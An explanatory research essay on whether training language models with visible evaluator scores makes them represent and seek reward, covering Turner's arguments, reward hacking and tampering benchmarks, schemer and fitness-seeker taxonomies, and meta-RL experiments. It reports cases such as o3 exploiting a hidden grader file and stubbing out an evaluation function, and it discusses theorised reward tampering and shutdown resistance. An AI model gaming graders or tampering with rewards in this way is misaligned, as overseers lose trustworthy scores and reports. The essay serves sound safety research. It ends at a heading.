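# Does training on visible evaluator scores teach models to represent and seek reward?

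## How scores enter training and what seeking them would mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a set of unit tests that run the model's code, a second language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reward is the number that the training program computes from the grader's score.

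A model that has gone through this process tends to score well. Training may have made it better at the tasks, or it may have made it attend to the grader and work out what the grader will accept. Both explanations predict the same behavior when the grader rewards exactly what the developers wanted. The second seems more plausible when the model can see its score, or the rules behind it, while it works. Experiments have to settle whether this exposure builds an internal representation of the score and whether that representation then drives the model's choices, but the way training works limits the possible answers.

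### From a score to an update

In each round of training, the program draws a task from a dataset and has the model sample several answers. The grader gives each answer a number. The program compares each number with the average for that task, nudges the network's parameters, and moves on to the next task. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the whole family of algorithms to one shape. For a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it is

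$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ for input $x$. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that turns inputs into actions. The gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ gives the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is a single number for how much better than average the answer scored. In the simplest version, it is the reward minus the group's mean reward.

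The formula comes from differentiating the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, with respect to the parameters $\theta$. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so the grader's score for a given answer is a constant that multiplies the gradient of that answer's probability. The grader affects the update only through this score.

Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list, and the grader runs three unit tests. The model samples two answers. The first sorts the list and averages the two middle values when the length is even, so it passes and gets a score of 1. The second doesn't handle even-length lists, so it fails and gets 0. Subtracting the mean score of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The update then changes the parameters to make the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

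A toy policy that can give only these two answers shows how large the update is. It has one adjustable number for each answer and starts with even odds. For the correct answer, the gradient is (+0.5, −0.5), and multiplying by +0.5 gives (+0.25, −0.25). For the failing answer, the gradient is (−0.5, +0.5), and multiplying by −0.5 also gives (+0.25, −0.25). Both samples therefore produce the same update, and applying it once with a step size of 1 raises the probability of the correct function from 50 to about 62 percent.

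If the grader gives 101 and 100 instead, the mean is 100.5, the advantages are still +0.5 and −0.5, and the update is identical. If both answers pass, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that round. The widely used algorithm GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which here gives +1 and −1, and many recipes penalize the model for drifting too far from where it started. None of this changes the role of the score. In the code that Lambert prints, that role amounts to a single multiplication of each answer's log-probability by its advantage.

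So in ordinary training the model never reads the 1 or the 0. Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* argues that reinforcement learning is closer to breeding from the dogs that sit, without ever giving any dog a biscuit, than to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits, as people picture it. The most important qualification here, which a reader raised in a comment under the essay, is that a developer could feed the reward value to the model as an input, though this is not common practice. Researchers disagree about what this implies about a trained model's goals.

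A model can learn a good deal about how the grader will judge its answer from the task itself, such as when a prompt asks for a Python function and the folder also contains a file of tests.

### Four ways a score becomes visible

The most literal way to show a model its scores is to print them between attempts. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a task, scored its answer, and prompted it again with the task and all its earlier answers, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number. They kept the model's parameters fixed throughout. Its performance on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, simulated science tasks and competition mathematics improved as the record grew, and dropped when they removed the rewards. They conclude that something like reinforcement learning happens inside the context.

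But the prompts also included instructions for using the scores. One version alternated between telling the model to try something different from its past answers and telling it to build on the best-scoring ones, while another let the model choose between the two. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies the plain form, in which a fixed template pastes in past attempts and their rewards without summarizing them, and argues that this is closer to learning from examples in a prompt than to reinforcement learning.

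Timing limits what this route can do. A language model writes from left to right, so a number printed after an attempt cannot have influenced that attempt. If the median function fails and the next prompt shows a reward of 0, the second try can respond to the 0. An experimenter who allows one try and then prints the score has shown the model nothing it could use in that episode. For a displayed score to shape what training reinforces, there must be later text by the model, in the same episode, that can depend on it. (A model may also come to expect a score from having met many of them, but then the expectation is at work and the particular number is not.)

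A developer can instead put the score before the action, as an instruction. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on recorded sequences in which each action followed a number giving the total reward still to come. At run time, the user enters the total reward they want, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. In an illustrative example, a network trained only on random walks through a graph produced shortest paths when given the highest achievable total reward.

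Developers have also trained language models this way. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) conditioned pretraining text on scores from a reward model. A later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the method, which puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line, depending on whether its score reaches a threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) writes the score into the prompt as a number. A recent robot controller, *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), receives the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before it moves. During training, a separate network determines the label, and the developers omit it at random so that the controller can also run without it.

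Models of this kind certainly process the score, since it is part of their input, but the score works as a request. Chen and colleagues point out that the user can specify 1 for success or 0 for failure, and a network that aims for failure when given a 0 is not seeking reward. It reproduces the behavior that went with that number in its training data. Finding a clean internal representation of the score, even one that steers behavior, therefore does not show that a model prefers high scores to low ones.

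A third route is the environment, where the model may be able to read the grader's code or criteria before it answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) show two examples from training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one, a hidden file called grader.py in the model's workspace checks for a particular string-parsing pattern, and the model adds that pattern to code that doesn't need it. In the other, the user asks for an odd number while a block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number. Højmark and colleagues say they picked these transcripts for effect.

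*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one suite of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. The second suite was also harder and used different supporting software, so the gap can't be attributed to visibility alone. METR also notes that its test scores were not rewards, because they were not used to update the model. If o3 was seeking high scores, it acquired that tendency in earlier training.

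The last route is through training documents that describe how developers grade models, and it leaves no trace in the prompt. A model that has learned from such documents that automated graders favor list comprehensions may carry that belief into every coding task. Højmark and colleagues deliberately instill beliefs of this sort, and cite earlier work by Marks and colleagues that did the same with beliefs about what reward models prefer. This route complicates comparisons between visible and hidden scores, because the model keeps what it has already learned about graders even when the score is removed from the prompt.

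### Knowing, representing and seeking

The verbs need care, since a model can satisfy one and fail the next. None of them implies experience or feeling.

A model knows about its score if, when asked, it can say correctly what will grade its output and how. A model represents its score while acting if its activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, carry information about the grader or the expected score as it works. A model might explain unit tests correctly when asked but have no information about them in its activations while it writes the median function. A model seeks its score, or is reward-seeking, if it chooses its actions because of what it believes the grader rewards. Researchers can test this by changing the model's belief about the grader, holding the task fixed, and seeing whether the code changes. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking in nearly these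 terms. They treat it as a matter of degree and require both an internal representation of the grader and behavior that depends on beliefs about what earns the grader's approval.

A model can represent reward without seeking it. It may reason about the grader at length and then ignore it in favor of other values. A model can also score highly without representing or seeking reward. A well-known agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race, and it had no concept of a grader.

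Reward-seeking is terminal when a model pursues the score for its own sake, and instrumental when it pursues the score as a means to something else, such as keeping the training process from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish the two, because while a grader is present both kinds of model do what they believe it rewards. Their behavior would differ only once the grader could no longer affect the instrumental seeker's underlying goal. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, so the same model could seek a grader's reward in coding tasks that resemble its training and rely on ordinary cues about user satisfaction in casual chat.

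### Hacking and tampering

Reward hacking and reward tampering describe what a model does to get its score. Reward-seeking describes why. The median function can carry all three.

If the model can read the test file, which holds three lists and their medians, it could write a function that recognizes those lists and returns the stored answers. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that over all stochastic policies this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Hardly any real grader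 can meet that standard, and three unit tests are especially unlikely to.

The model could also leave its function broken and edit the test file so that every check passes. This is reward tampering, which changes the mechanism that computes or stores the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats it as one branch of reward hacking and lists what an agent might interfere with: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations it relies on, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the result. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also includes tampering with both the reward program's source code and its output. METR caught o3 doing something very similar when it replaced an evaluation function with a stub that always reported success.

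Both kinds of cheating are easy to set up in a laboratory. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark of programming problems in which a model can hardcode the test cases or edit the test files. It checks for cheating with held-out tests, language-model judges, and a detector for edited files. The judges worked very well on unambiguous cases, while the held-out tests added little.

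Such detectors don't identify a model's motive. If a model writes a correct median function with a list comprehension instead of a loop because it believes the grader favors list comprehensions, it is seeking reward, even though it hasn't hacked anything and the user is well served. Another model might hardcode the three answers because earlier updates reinforced that habit, without any belief about the grader playing a part. That model would be hacking without seeking reward. On one METR task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. The evaluators counted this as reward hacking because past hacking in training might have instilled the behavior. Either a habit or a mistaken belief about where the score comes from could explain it.

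### Instruments for telling them apart

Behavior alone doesn't settle a model's motive, so researchers look inside the model or intervene on it. A probe is a small classifier, or a single direction in activation space, used to detect a concept such as "this will pass" in the model's activations. It can show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Steering adds or removes such a direction while the model runs to see whether its behavior changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, so researchers can look for a grader-related feature without deciding beforehand what it should look like.

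Synthetic document finetuning is meant to change a model's beliefs. Researchers train the model on invented articles, memos and manuals that treat a claim as true, for instance that graders prefer double quotes, until the model behaves as if the claim were true. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known trait, such as pleasing its grader, so that they can check whether a measurement method can detect it.

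## The dispute over whether reward becomes a model's goal

Reward is a multiplier in the update rule, but that doesn't mean the trained model will have high reward as a goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, based an argument on this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reinforcement learning is usually described as learning to "maximize a numerical reward signal", in the standard textbook's words, and Turner says he still believed this after a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. He came to think that the description confuses what a training algorithm does with what the trained system tries to do.

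### Turner's argument

Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely next time. Those thoughts might be that the shop is nearby or that an evening with friends will be fun, and neither is about reward. The person becomes more likely to go out for pizza but no more likely to think about reward circuitry. If the person had instead been thinking that pizza would activate that circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and enough repetitions could produce someone who eats for the sake of the reward. Turner therefore accepts that a learner could come to want reward, but he thinks this most naturally starts from decisions already motivated by reward, which training doesn't automatically produce.

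He then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens routines for spotting trash and throwing it away. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes its network, and that it could take the button for itself. Turner asks why it would, since its decisions come from routines about trash, and pressing the button would turn it into a system that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor. A robot that cares about trash and understands this has a reason to leave the button alone.

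Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already formally derived a similar condition in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They concluded that an agent's ability to rewrite its own code is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function (its present ranking of outcomes). The trash robot meets both conditions because Turner describes it that way, but whether a trained language model meets either is an empirical question.

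The pizza story also goes slightly beyond what the mathematics supports. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this as not generally true of policy gradients, and the essay now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. An update raises the probability of the sampled answer through whichever parameter changes do so most readily. Those changes may not be in the parts of the network that produced the answer, so one can't infer from a rewarded transcript which "thoughts" the update strengthened.

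Turner's essay gives two replies to the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce systems that want high reward. First, evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. Second, selecting for reward equally selects for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as hard for reaching red objects. The second reply works only while the correlation is perfect. Once the grader makes mistakes, a model that tracks the grader outscores a model that tracks the task, so training favors tracking the grader.

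Some algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner thinks these proofs are irrelevant to real systems because they assume that the agent explores everything. If a drug on the far side of the world gave high reward, such an algorithm would propagate that reward back through every intermediate step until the agent set off to take the drug. Real agents don't try every action, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

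A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from scored attempts without learning a model of the environment to plan with. The usual algorithms for training language models belong to this family. He also defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. In the median function example from the previous section, such a system would leave the function broken and write a pass into the score file rather than write a correct function that a bug would record as a failure. The definition is purely behavioral, and Turner says explicitly that a system could meet it with no internal representation of reward. A probe that finds no such representation therefore would not rule out that a model is a reward optimizer.

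### Systems that maximize reward by construction

Some systems do search for reward. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws several answers from a language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The program does the searching, and the language model needn't have any information about the search.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, is a more contested case. It looks ahead through possible moves, using a neural network to estimate how good each position is. The writer Gwern argued against Turner that with enough search the program reaches the ends of games, where actual wins and losses override any errors in the network's estimates. On this view, the network is a cache for a search that maximizes reward. Turner answered that the search relies on the learned estimates, which may track something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing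 pieces. He would concede the point if the program chose its moves mostly by searching on the reward signal itself. Watching the program play can't settle the dispute, because the reward in Go only records who won, so a program that pursues victory plays the same moves as one that pursues the record of victory.

Gwern's other objection falls within Turner's stated scope and bears directly on visible scores. Suppose a model-free algorithm trains a simple network to choose between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, so the network learns to pull left. If the rewards are swapped after training ends, the network keeps pulling left, because it learned the action without learning why it was rewarded. Suppose the same algorithm instead trains a network that has a memory and sees its past rewards, and the rewards are occasionally swapped during training. After a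 swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, receives no reward, and switches, even with its parameters frozen. Model-free training has then produced a policy that infers which lever gives the reward and pulls it.

Only the second network can read and remember its scores. But the example doesn't show that this network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Pulling levers has no purpose apart from earning reward, so there is no task the network could complete by giving up reward, and Turner's test can't be run on it.

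An older theoretical literature reaches more alarming conclusions. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), considered an agent patterned on AIXI, an idealized and uncomputable planner that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected future utility. They gave it a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its own inputs, including the reward. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that such a box exists and $\bar r$ the reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Programming the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth at least $p$. Ignoring it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would earn full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

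$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

The agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91 percent sure if it earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau also argue that once the environment can alter the agent's code, a reward-maximizing agent can have the same best strategy as an agent that aims only to survive. They present these claims as "statements" with "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for stricter results.

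*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent may come to seek reward because it cannot tell from its evidence what the reward is for. A developer sends a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that the satisfactory thing is the reward being sent, and no observation can refute this. The agent then has an incentive to take control of how the reward is sent.

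These results concern agents that choose actions by their expected reward, and whether trained models do this is in dispute. Turner grants that AIXI would seize its reward channel but doubts that any real system trained by reinforcement learning tends towards AIXI. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* defines a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimizes a reward signal. It examines only whether the training objective is sound, not whether a trained model adopts that objective. It also assumes that the agent receives the observed reward as an input, which is not the case in ordinary language-model training. Under these assumptions, an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can and if doing so would raise the reward it observes.

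*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that the conclusion also applies to trained systems. It says a simple agent may merely associate reward with actions that satisfy people, while a smarter one sees that tampering would yield more reward. Since training maximizes expected reward, the paper argues, the optimal policy includes tampering and stopping humans from switching the agent off. Turner cites Bengio as someone who still treats reward maximization as true by definition. I think Turner could fairly object that the argument's weak step is moving from a policy that training has improved for reward to one that is optimal for it.

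### Why tracking the grader could pay everywhere

A more modest argument doesn't depend on optimal policies. Sorting a list before averaging its middle values helps a model write median functions and little else, while asking what the tests will check helps with almost any coding task. If training reinforces both habits whenever they help, it will reinforce asking about the tests on far more tasks. Turner noted in 2022 that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen its reward-directed thinking, while only one would strengthen each specific skill. He answered that the same training also selects for agents that simply do the tasks.

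Ajeya Cotra says a model is "playing the training game" when it uses its understanding of its training to do whatever will score well. In her appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, she puts the burden of proof on those who expect a powerful model not to do this. She thinks they are in effect claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the best available policy. She would want researchers to correctly predict such shortfalls many times before relying on one.

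*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes how training could make reward a model's goal. In an unfamiliar training environment, a model has no specialized habit to use but may still know what would score well. Acting on that knowledge earns reward, and the update strengthens the general motive to seek it. The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Developers may use only a few reward functions, so one habit for each would be enough. Acting on habit is also faster than reasoning about a grader. And many current models probably finish training without trying hacks that would have earned reward, and an update can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples. This last point is also a fair answer to Cotra, since it identifies a specific shortfall in what models try during training.

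Alex Meinke expressed the argument as equations in *Physics of RL*. His toy model divides attempts at a task into those that reason about the grader and those that don't. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with use and can in principle reach 100%, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In a single environment, grader-focused reasoning takes over if it starts out more successful and ordinary skill doesn't catch up too fast, or if the two start out equally successful and grader-focused reasoning improves faster. With many similar environments, the equations keep their form but the effective learning rates rise. Meinke finds that grader-focused reasoning can take over even when it is rarer at the start, if training is diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when initial frequency and training diversity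 are plotted on logarithmic scales.

Simulations with more varied environments supported the same conclusion, but the result depends almost entirely on two assumptions, that reasoning about the grader helps on average and that it transfers at least as well as direct skill. As a commenter pointed out, the model also leaves out the effort the extra reasoning takes, and a strategy that takes more effort and still depends on ordinary skill may never be worth learning. Meinke himself calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. He proposes training small model organisms in which researchers can set the initial advantage and measure the transfer, so that experiments could at least test, and possibly refute, the claim that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

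### What Turner took back

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had argued that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, so reward-seeking must start early in training to become a system's main goal. Since the system knows nothing about reward at that stage, he concluded, it will have learned to care about other things by the time it could start caring about reward. This argument fits humans, who value their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system, and robots that learn from scratch. But a language model has read about reward and reward optimization before it receives its first score. In 2022 Turner had flagged pretrained models as a case he had not analyzed, and he now says he didn't understand them well enough.

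He gives three reasons for thinking reward optimization is more likely than he once did. First, models already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning, and if reward-directed reasoning can occur from the start, reinforcement learning can strengthen it. Second, pretraining text contains many clever AIs that pursue reward, and a model that represents itself as a clever AI may imitate them. Third, he now thinks a model's priorities are easier to shape in general. He suggests that one could probably get a reward optimizer by asking for one, or by generating training examples under an instruction to maximize reward and then training on them with the instruction removed. Producing a reward optimizer by this last method would provide little evidence about whether visible scores alone can produce one.

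Turner still holds his main claims that reward is not by definition a system's goal, that realistic reward functions don't represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal. He separates these claims from the cheating now observed in language models. He calls hardcoding the answers to unit tests specification gaming, and he never predicted that it wouldn't happen. For evidence about the signal itself, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never altered its own reward function when it could. This distinction is consistent with the 2022 essay, which was about the reward signal from its opening lines. It also means that Turner could be right about models' motives even if they cheat constantly.

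He still expects that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, and he has attached two questions with criteria for settling them. The first resolves yes if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes an increase in the reward signal without task completion over task completion without the increase, more than 70 percent of the time across diverse tasks.
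- The behavior came from standard reinforcement learning, without an explicit instruction to maximize reward or finetuning on demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by manipulating stored values or deceiving the process that assigns rewards. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

The second question is whether the cause is reinforcement learning rather than what the model has read about AI. It resolves yes if the first question does and at least one of three conditions holds: the result replicates in a model that never saw text about AI, it persists after a reliable method is used to remove stereotypes of AIs behaving badly, or credible analysis traces it to the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone.

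The third condition on Turner's first question is narrower than his concept of reward optimization. He says that the concept includes choosing actions because they maximize reward, even without tampering, and that researchers don't yet know how to test for this reliably. In his view, a model's talk of reward in its reasoning doesn't settle whether it is choosing actions for that reason. A model that writes list comprehensions only to please its grader is reward-seeking in the sense Højmark and colleagues use, but Turner's first question would not resolve yes however many such models were found.

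### Knowledge without a drive

Even if Turner is right that training doesn't instill a desire for reward, a model might still behave as if it had one. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and adjust their behavior. A recent account of language models applies the idea to training. On this account, a pretrained model already knows what reward models and alignment evaluations are, but this knowledge doesn't incline it to pursue a score, just as people don't seek out an experience merely because they hear it releases a lot of dopamine. The model can, however, recognize that a task looks like a test and guess what the test is for. Because no grading rule captures exactly what its designers wanted, acting on a good guess sometimes scores higher than honest work on the task, and reinforcement learning then makes guessing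 more frequent.

The evidence offered for this comes from an experimental OpenAI model that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, helped to study. The model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.0 percent of runs at an early checkpoint of training aimed only at capabilities, and in 20.6 percent at a late one. It speculated about what the scoring might reward and tried to recall similar evaluations, and in some runs it searched for the grading script. The search is harder to explain without attributing motives to the model, because it looks much like wanting something from the script. The proponent of the account without motives concedes that the interpretations are hardest to separate here.

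The disagreement with reward-seeking is in one respect smaller than it sounds, because a model already counts as reward-seeking if its guess about the grader changes its answer, whether or not it has a drive for reward. The account still differs in its predictions. If it is right, models should reason about the grader less when there are no evaluation cues, or when someone credibly tells them that nobody is grading them. This reasoning should also increase more with a model's knowledge and reasoning ability than with how strongly it pursues goals.

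### Fitness-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, accepts that a motive may form and distinguishes several candidates. Redwood uses "fitness" for whatever causes a pattern of thinking to survive training and shape the deployed model's behavior. Reward is one such cause, but a model might aim at something else. A reward-on-the-episode seeker aims for a high score on the current episode. A return-on-the-action seeker aims for whatever reinforces its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. These two behave alike when the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting. A deployment influence seeker aims to be the system that does the work in deployment, and will give up reward to achieve that.

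All of these differ from a schemer, Redwood's term for a model that wants influence in deployment as a means to some long-term goal. A schemer must also reason, roughly, "do well in training because it serves my goal, and stop when it doesn't". If training never calls on the second half of that reasoning, the model may lose it and become a plain reward-seeker. This is a speculative reason to take terminal seeking seriously. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a counting argument on the other side, that many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, while comparatively few would make it a fitness-seeker.

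Redwood proposes "honest tests" to tell the motives apart. Developers give a model real control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container and tell it the truth about the situation. A model that cares only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers may then decline to deploy it. A model that seeks influence over its deployment should behave well to avoid detection, as should a schemer. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training against bad results may just teach it to disbelieve the next offer.

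A follow-up, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, adds a prediction that is easier to check. Fitness-seekers should change their behavior quickly when the reward changes, because they mainly need to update their beliefs about what earns reward and can work out the rest, whereas a model with a collection of habits would have to learn new ones. A small amount of training might be enough to redirect a fitness-seeker, as might a description of the new reward in the prompt if the model has learned to trust such descriptions.

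Redwood acknowledges that it is less clear what a reward-seeker does when no reward is available. A "conditioning" seeker acts on the possibility that it is in training, even if the evidence is slim, so it behaves as usual. A "non-conditioning" seeker gives its desire for reward less weight as it grows more confident that it is in deployment, so its other motives, good or bad, take over. Training somewhat favors conditioning, because a model loses reward if it pursues reward less when it wrongly thinks it is deployed. Redwood expects this pressure to be weak if, during training, the model is never as confident that it is deployed as it will be in real use.

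### Four rival accounts

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that these motives can produce identical behavior in training but different behavior afterwards. It adds that reflection during deployment may change a model's motives again, perhaps more than training did. The table therefore describes a model soon after training. Each row shows a single motive, but real models are likely to have a mixture.

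Showing the model a score is the least informative of the three manipulations, because a response to the score is consistent with every account. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader is better for identifying habits. Removing the grader can distinguish mere knowledge from a motive, but only if the model believes the grader is gone, and a conditioning seeker never fully acts on that belief. To distinguish terminal from instrumental seeking, the experimenter has to offer reward that the model can get only by giving up something an instrumental seeker would want to protect.

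| Account | When the score or its rule is shown | When beliefs about the grader change and the task stays the same | When no grader is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned habits only | The model responds where training built a habit of using such information. An unfamiliar rule has little effect. | Little changes until further training builds new habits. | The same habits continue wherever the task resembles training. |
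| Knowledge without motive | The model works out what the evaluator wants, and this can shape its answer. | The answer shifts towards the new belief while the setting looks like an evaluation. | Reasoning about the grader fades and ordinary work on the task resumes. |
| Terminal seeking | The model follows the rule even against the user's intent, and takes a credible offer of reward for bad behavior. | Behavior moves quickly to whatever the model now believes earns reward. | A conditioning seeker acts as if still in training. In a non-conditioning seeker, other motives take over. |
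| Instrumental seeking | The model follows the rule while a high score serves its further goal, and refuses reward that would endanger that goal. | Behavior moves quickly, as long as scoring well still serves the goal. | The model stops pursuing the score and pursues the further goal directly. |

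## Comparing training with visible and hidden scores

The most direct way to test the effect of visible scores is to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, showing scores to only one, and compare the results. Researchers have run similar experiments, which show that training can teach a model to use feedback from earlier attempts, and that showing models their scores and asking them to reflect can lead them to cheat. These findings don't establish whether training on visible scores teaches a model to seek high scores.

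### Why a visible score changes what training can teach

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list, but doesn't say what to do when the list has an even number of items. Half of the graders want the average of the two middle values and half want the lower of the two. The model gets two attempts in the same context. Each attempt earns 1 if it matches the grader's convention and 0 otherwise.

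If the scores stay hidden, no policy can have an expected total above 1 point over two attempts, because each attempt has a 50% chance of scoring 1. If the first score appears before the second attempt, the model can repeat its function after a 1 and switch conventions after a 0. Its expected score is then half a point on the first attempt and a full point on the second. Over $k$ attempts, the expected total is $k - \tfrac{1}{2}$ points for a policy that uses the scores and $\tfrac{k}{2}$ for one that ignores them.

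With hidden scores, both conventions earn 0.5 on average at the second attempt, so the updates from the ordinary rule cancel out over many tasks. With visible scores, switching after a 0 always earns 1 and repeating always earns 0, so the same rule favors switching. Reinforcement learning can therefore train a model to read its scores if they carry information that a later attempt can use.

None of this requires the model to seek the score. The model infers from the 0 which function the grader's designer had in mind, and it could do so more easily from an error message with the expected output.

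Meta-reinforcement learning deliberately uses this incentive. It trains a policy across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones. RL², which Yan Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, used a recurrent network, whose memory carries information forward from earlier steps. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes newer versions in which a transformer receives the whole sequence of past actions, observations and rewards. The trained policy is itself a learning procedure, as in Gwern's example of a network that receives its past rewards as input. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) defines such a procedure as any mapping from a history to a distribution over actions.

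Song and colleagues trace the name "in-context reinforcement learning" to 2023 work by Laskin and others. The networks in that work improved with experience on new bandit problems (choices among levers with unknown rewards), even when the best levers were the opposite of the best ones in training. A network that had only memorized the best levers from training would have failed.

Decision transformers and language models pretrained on preference markers also take a score as input, but for them the score specifies how good the output should be. A decision transformer given a 0 therefore produces actions typical of failure, whereas a meta-trained policy that has just scored 0 tries something else.

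Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, 2025) ran the closest thing to a matched training comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two puzzle games and a simulated web shop. In the ordinary arm, the model made 24 independent attempts at each task. In the other, called LaMer, it made eight series of up to three attempts, wrote a reflection after each attempt, and kept the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. Both arms used the same number of attempts per update.

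LaMer also credits an action with what happens in later attempts. If $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward that follows step $t$ within attempt $n$, the action's total return is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts and $\gamma$, normally 0.6, discounts later ones. Ignoring the discount within an attempt, a failed first try that leads to a success worth 1 on the third earns 0.36. This extra term rewards gathering information. Even without it, the model has an incentive to use information, since a second attempt that makes good use of the first one's score earns its own reward.

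The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved, with the strongest of the ordinary methods for comparison.

| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

LaMer's advantage comes almost entirely after the first attempt, as one would expect if the model had learned to use its history. But the score is only one part of that history. When Jiang and colleagues varied what the model could see, reflections alone worked better than attempts alone on all three tasks (56.4 against 34.8 percent on Sokoban), and slightly better than both together. A series also ends as soon as an attempt succeeds, so even without a printed score, the model could infer from a new attempt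 that the last one failed.

### How well models read scores without special training

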